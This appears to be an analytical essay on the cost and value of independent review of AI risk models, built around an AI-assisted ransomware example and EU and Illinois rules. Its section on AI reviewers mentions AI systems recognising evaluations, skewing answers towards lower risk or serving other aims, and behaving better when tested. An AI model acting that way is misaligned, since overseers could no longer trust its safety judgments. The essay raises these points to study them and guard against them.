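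A risk model of AI-assisted ransomware might have ten parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each of seven steps, and the loss per successful attack. They belong to four components, which cover the offenders, the attack, the losses and the AI test scores used to make the estimates. SaferAI's method requires most values for the case without AI and again at about five levels of AI ability, so ten parameters can require 60 numbers. The ten parameters also form 45 pairs.

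The workloads below are assumptions, for a panel of five.

| Task | Basis | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documents and question the builders | 5 reviewers, 2 days each | 10 |
| Check the parameters against their sources | 10 parameters, 1 day each | 10 |
| Screen every pair for dependence | 45 pairs, 2 reviewers, half an hour each | 6 |
| Examine the suspicious pairs closely | 9 pairs, 2 days each | 18 |
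| Rerun and test the code | 1 programmer | 4 |
| Look for missing routes to harm | 5 reviewers, 1 day each | 5 |
| Write the report and check the repairs | Shared | 7 |
| Total | | 60 |

At $2,000 a day, close to the rate implied by the nuclear industry's figures, the panel costs $120,000. Another 15 days of the builders' time brings the total to $150,000. A nuclear review team uses a similar number of person-days in two weeks, which suggests the estimate is not absurd.

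The panel's 60 person-days are a lot, however, compared with the work of building the risk model. Murray and colleagues report that experts may need up to a month of part-time work to estimate the parameters of one risk model. If nine experts each work ten days, they spend 90 person-days, and the panel would add two-thirds to that. Nuclear reviews add about a tenth to the work of building the model. SaferAI used far less review. One specialist reviewed the non-AI estimates in each of the nine risk models, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions yet.

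Larger risk models take longer to review, largely because they have more pairs of parameters to check for dependencies. A model with twenty parameters has 190 pairs, and on the same assumptions the panel would need about 146 days to review it, with two-thirds of that time spent on pairs. Reviewers could save time by first listing causes that would shift several parameters together, such as a misleading test score, but they might miss dependencies that have no obvious common cause.

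### What the review is worth

The value of a review depends on the decision it could change:

value = chance of a material error × chance of finding it × loss avoided by correcting it

Suppose a developer is considering extra monitoring that costs $4 million a year and would prevent half the damage that criminals do with its AI system. The risk model estimates that damage at $5 million a year. Monitoring would prevent $2.5 million of it, so the developer rejects it. If the true figure is $20 million, monitoring would prevent $10 million, and the mistake costs $6 million a year, or $500,000 a month.

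Assume a 30% chance that the risk model contains an error like this and a 40% chance that the panel finds it. The review starts when the AI system is released and takes two months, and the system stays in use for a year. Correcting the error then avoids ten months of losses:

0.30 × 0.40 × $5 million = $600,000

That is four times the cost of the review. But with a 10% chance of an error and a 20% chance of finding it, the review is worth only $100,000, which is less than it costs. Its value also falls by half if managers act on only half of what the panel finds. Reviewers can also do harm. If they talk the builders out of a sound estimate 5% of the time, and the developer buys monitoring it doesn't need, the expected loss is about $44,000.

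The correction mostly benefits the victims of ransomware, while the developer pays for both the review and the monitoring. A developer that considers only its own finances may therefore decline a review worth four times its price. This is the best argument for making review compulsory or paying for it from public funds.

For catastrophes, this test is almost too easy to pass. With the original chances, a $150,000 review pays for itself if correcting the error avoids $1.25 million in expected losses, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of a $1 billion disaster by an eighth of a percentage point. But almost any other safety measure of similar price would pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that review is the best use of the money.

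### When the AI system changes every few months

A correction to the monthly losses is worth less if the developer soon replaces the AI system and needs a new assessment, but each review in this table still costs $150,000.

| AI system replaced after | Value if the review starts at release | Value if the review ends by release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $600,000 | $720,000 |
| 6 months | $240,000 | $360,000 |
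| 4 months | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| 3 months | $60,000 | $180,000 |

A review that starts at release is worth its cost only if the system lasts at least four and a half months, while a review finished by release is still narrowly worth it if the system lasts three.

Some of what the reviewers learn stays useful after the AI system is replaced, so the table is too pessimistic in assuming that none of it does. A new system changes the test scores and many of the probabilities, but usually not whether the criminologist and the security specialist mean the same attackers. Suppose the developer replaces its system every three months, and half of all material errors are in structure that the four versions share. One full review at the first release and three short updates at $30,000 each cost $240,000 for the year. Correcting the shared errors is worth 0.5 × $600,000, or $300,000, and anything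 the updates find adds to that value.

It is therefore sensible to review the structure on its own timetable, before any release is imminent, and to check only the changed parameters for each release. A new AI system could make the old structure wrong without anyone noticing, for example by running attacks with no human criminal involved. The assumption register should therefore include a new route to harm as a trigger for another full review.

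### AI reviewers and the problem of circularity

AI systems can catch most planted errors in a scientific paper for very little money. In the ransomware example, they might do most of the 14 days of work on sources and code. If a person still needs four days to sort real faults from false alarms, the developer saves ten days, or $20,000. Speed matters more, because each month AI cuts from a review that starts at release is worth $60,000.

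The difficulty is that AI systems would be judging the danger of AI systems. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are taking part in an evaluation, and that their answers may then be biased or serve other aims. They also cite a study in which AI-generated estimates leaned towards situations common in training data, and catastrophes are not common there.

SaferAI's results give some reason for concern. Murray and colleagues had AI systems act as cybersecurity experts. The AI systems' probabilities closely followed those of the human experts, but they often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. They also estimated a lower total risk than the humans did, and the gap grew as the assessed AI became able to do harder tasks. Their ranges were narrower too, especially when the assessed AI was highly capable.

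If these are errors, they are the ones a developer would most welcome, but they may not be errors. The estimators reasonably doubted that success at Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, would carry over to real attacks. In another test, they gave answers within 3.6 percentage points of each other when working from two different measures of the same AI systems, though this agreement doesn't show that the estimates were right.

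Reviewers can rely on AI for work that a person can check, provided they remember that the AI may not report every fault. If it reports that a formula divides by the wrong number, for example, a programmer can confirm this in minutes, whatever the AI's motives. But nobody can confirm an AI's estimate that AI would raise the number of attackers by only 10%, so estimates like this should supplement human ones, not replace them.

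Planted errors could also test reviewers for bias. A tester would insert errors of equal size, some making AI look safer and others making it look more dangerous. A reviewer that caught more of the errors exaggerating the danger would be biased towards judging AI safe. An AI reviewer might recognise the test and behave better than usual, so a result showing no bias would be weaker evidence than one showing bias.

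### What current rules require

The European Union comes closest to requiring a risk model. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can show that they do so. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers.

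Companies that sign the code promise to model each systemic risk with "state-of-the-art" methods and to estimate its probability and severity. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody agrees what the state of the art is. The estimate can also be a single word such as "moderate", which gives a reviewer no calculation to check.

Before releasing an AI model, a signatory normally sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies. The report gives the results of the risk modelling, the reasons for accepting the risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if such a condition arises, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. This requirement is similar to the workshop's register of assumptions with triggers.

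The code requires independent evaluators to test what the AI model can do, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most such tests. A company may go without these evaluators if its AI model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches and finds nobody qualified. For the company's wider handling of risk, the code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". The AI Office can question a risk model that looks weak, but no independent reviewer has to examine how the risk model's parts fit together. According to the think tank interface, compulsory third-party assessment was arguably the most disputed point in the drafting.

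In the United States, California and New York require large AI developers to disclose how they assess and manage risks. Illinois added a requirement for independent verification in July 2026 (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no comparable requirement in the California and New York laws. From January 2028, the Illinois law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year.

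According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced AI and must explain any departures from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. Failing to have an audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

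This is mainly an audit of procedures. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of any outside involvement. An auditor could confirm that a company had surveyed its staff about automated research and published a summary, and the company could pass even if the survey offered answers as vague as Anthropic's did.

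The law does offer one way to have the risk model itself reviewed. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the auditor checks compliance. If a developer committed in its framework to having every risk model independently reviewed and to publishing the open findings, the auditor would check whether it had done so. But developers write their own frameworks, and Levi and colleagues list no requirement to include such a commitment.
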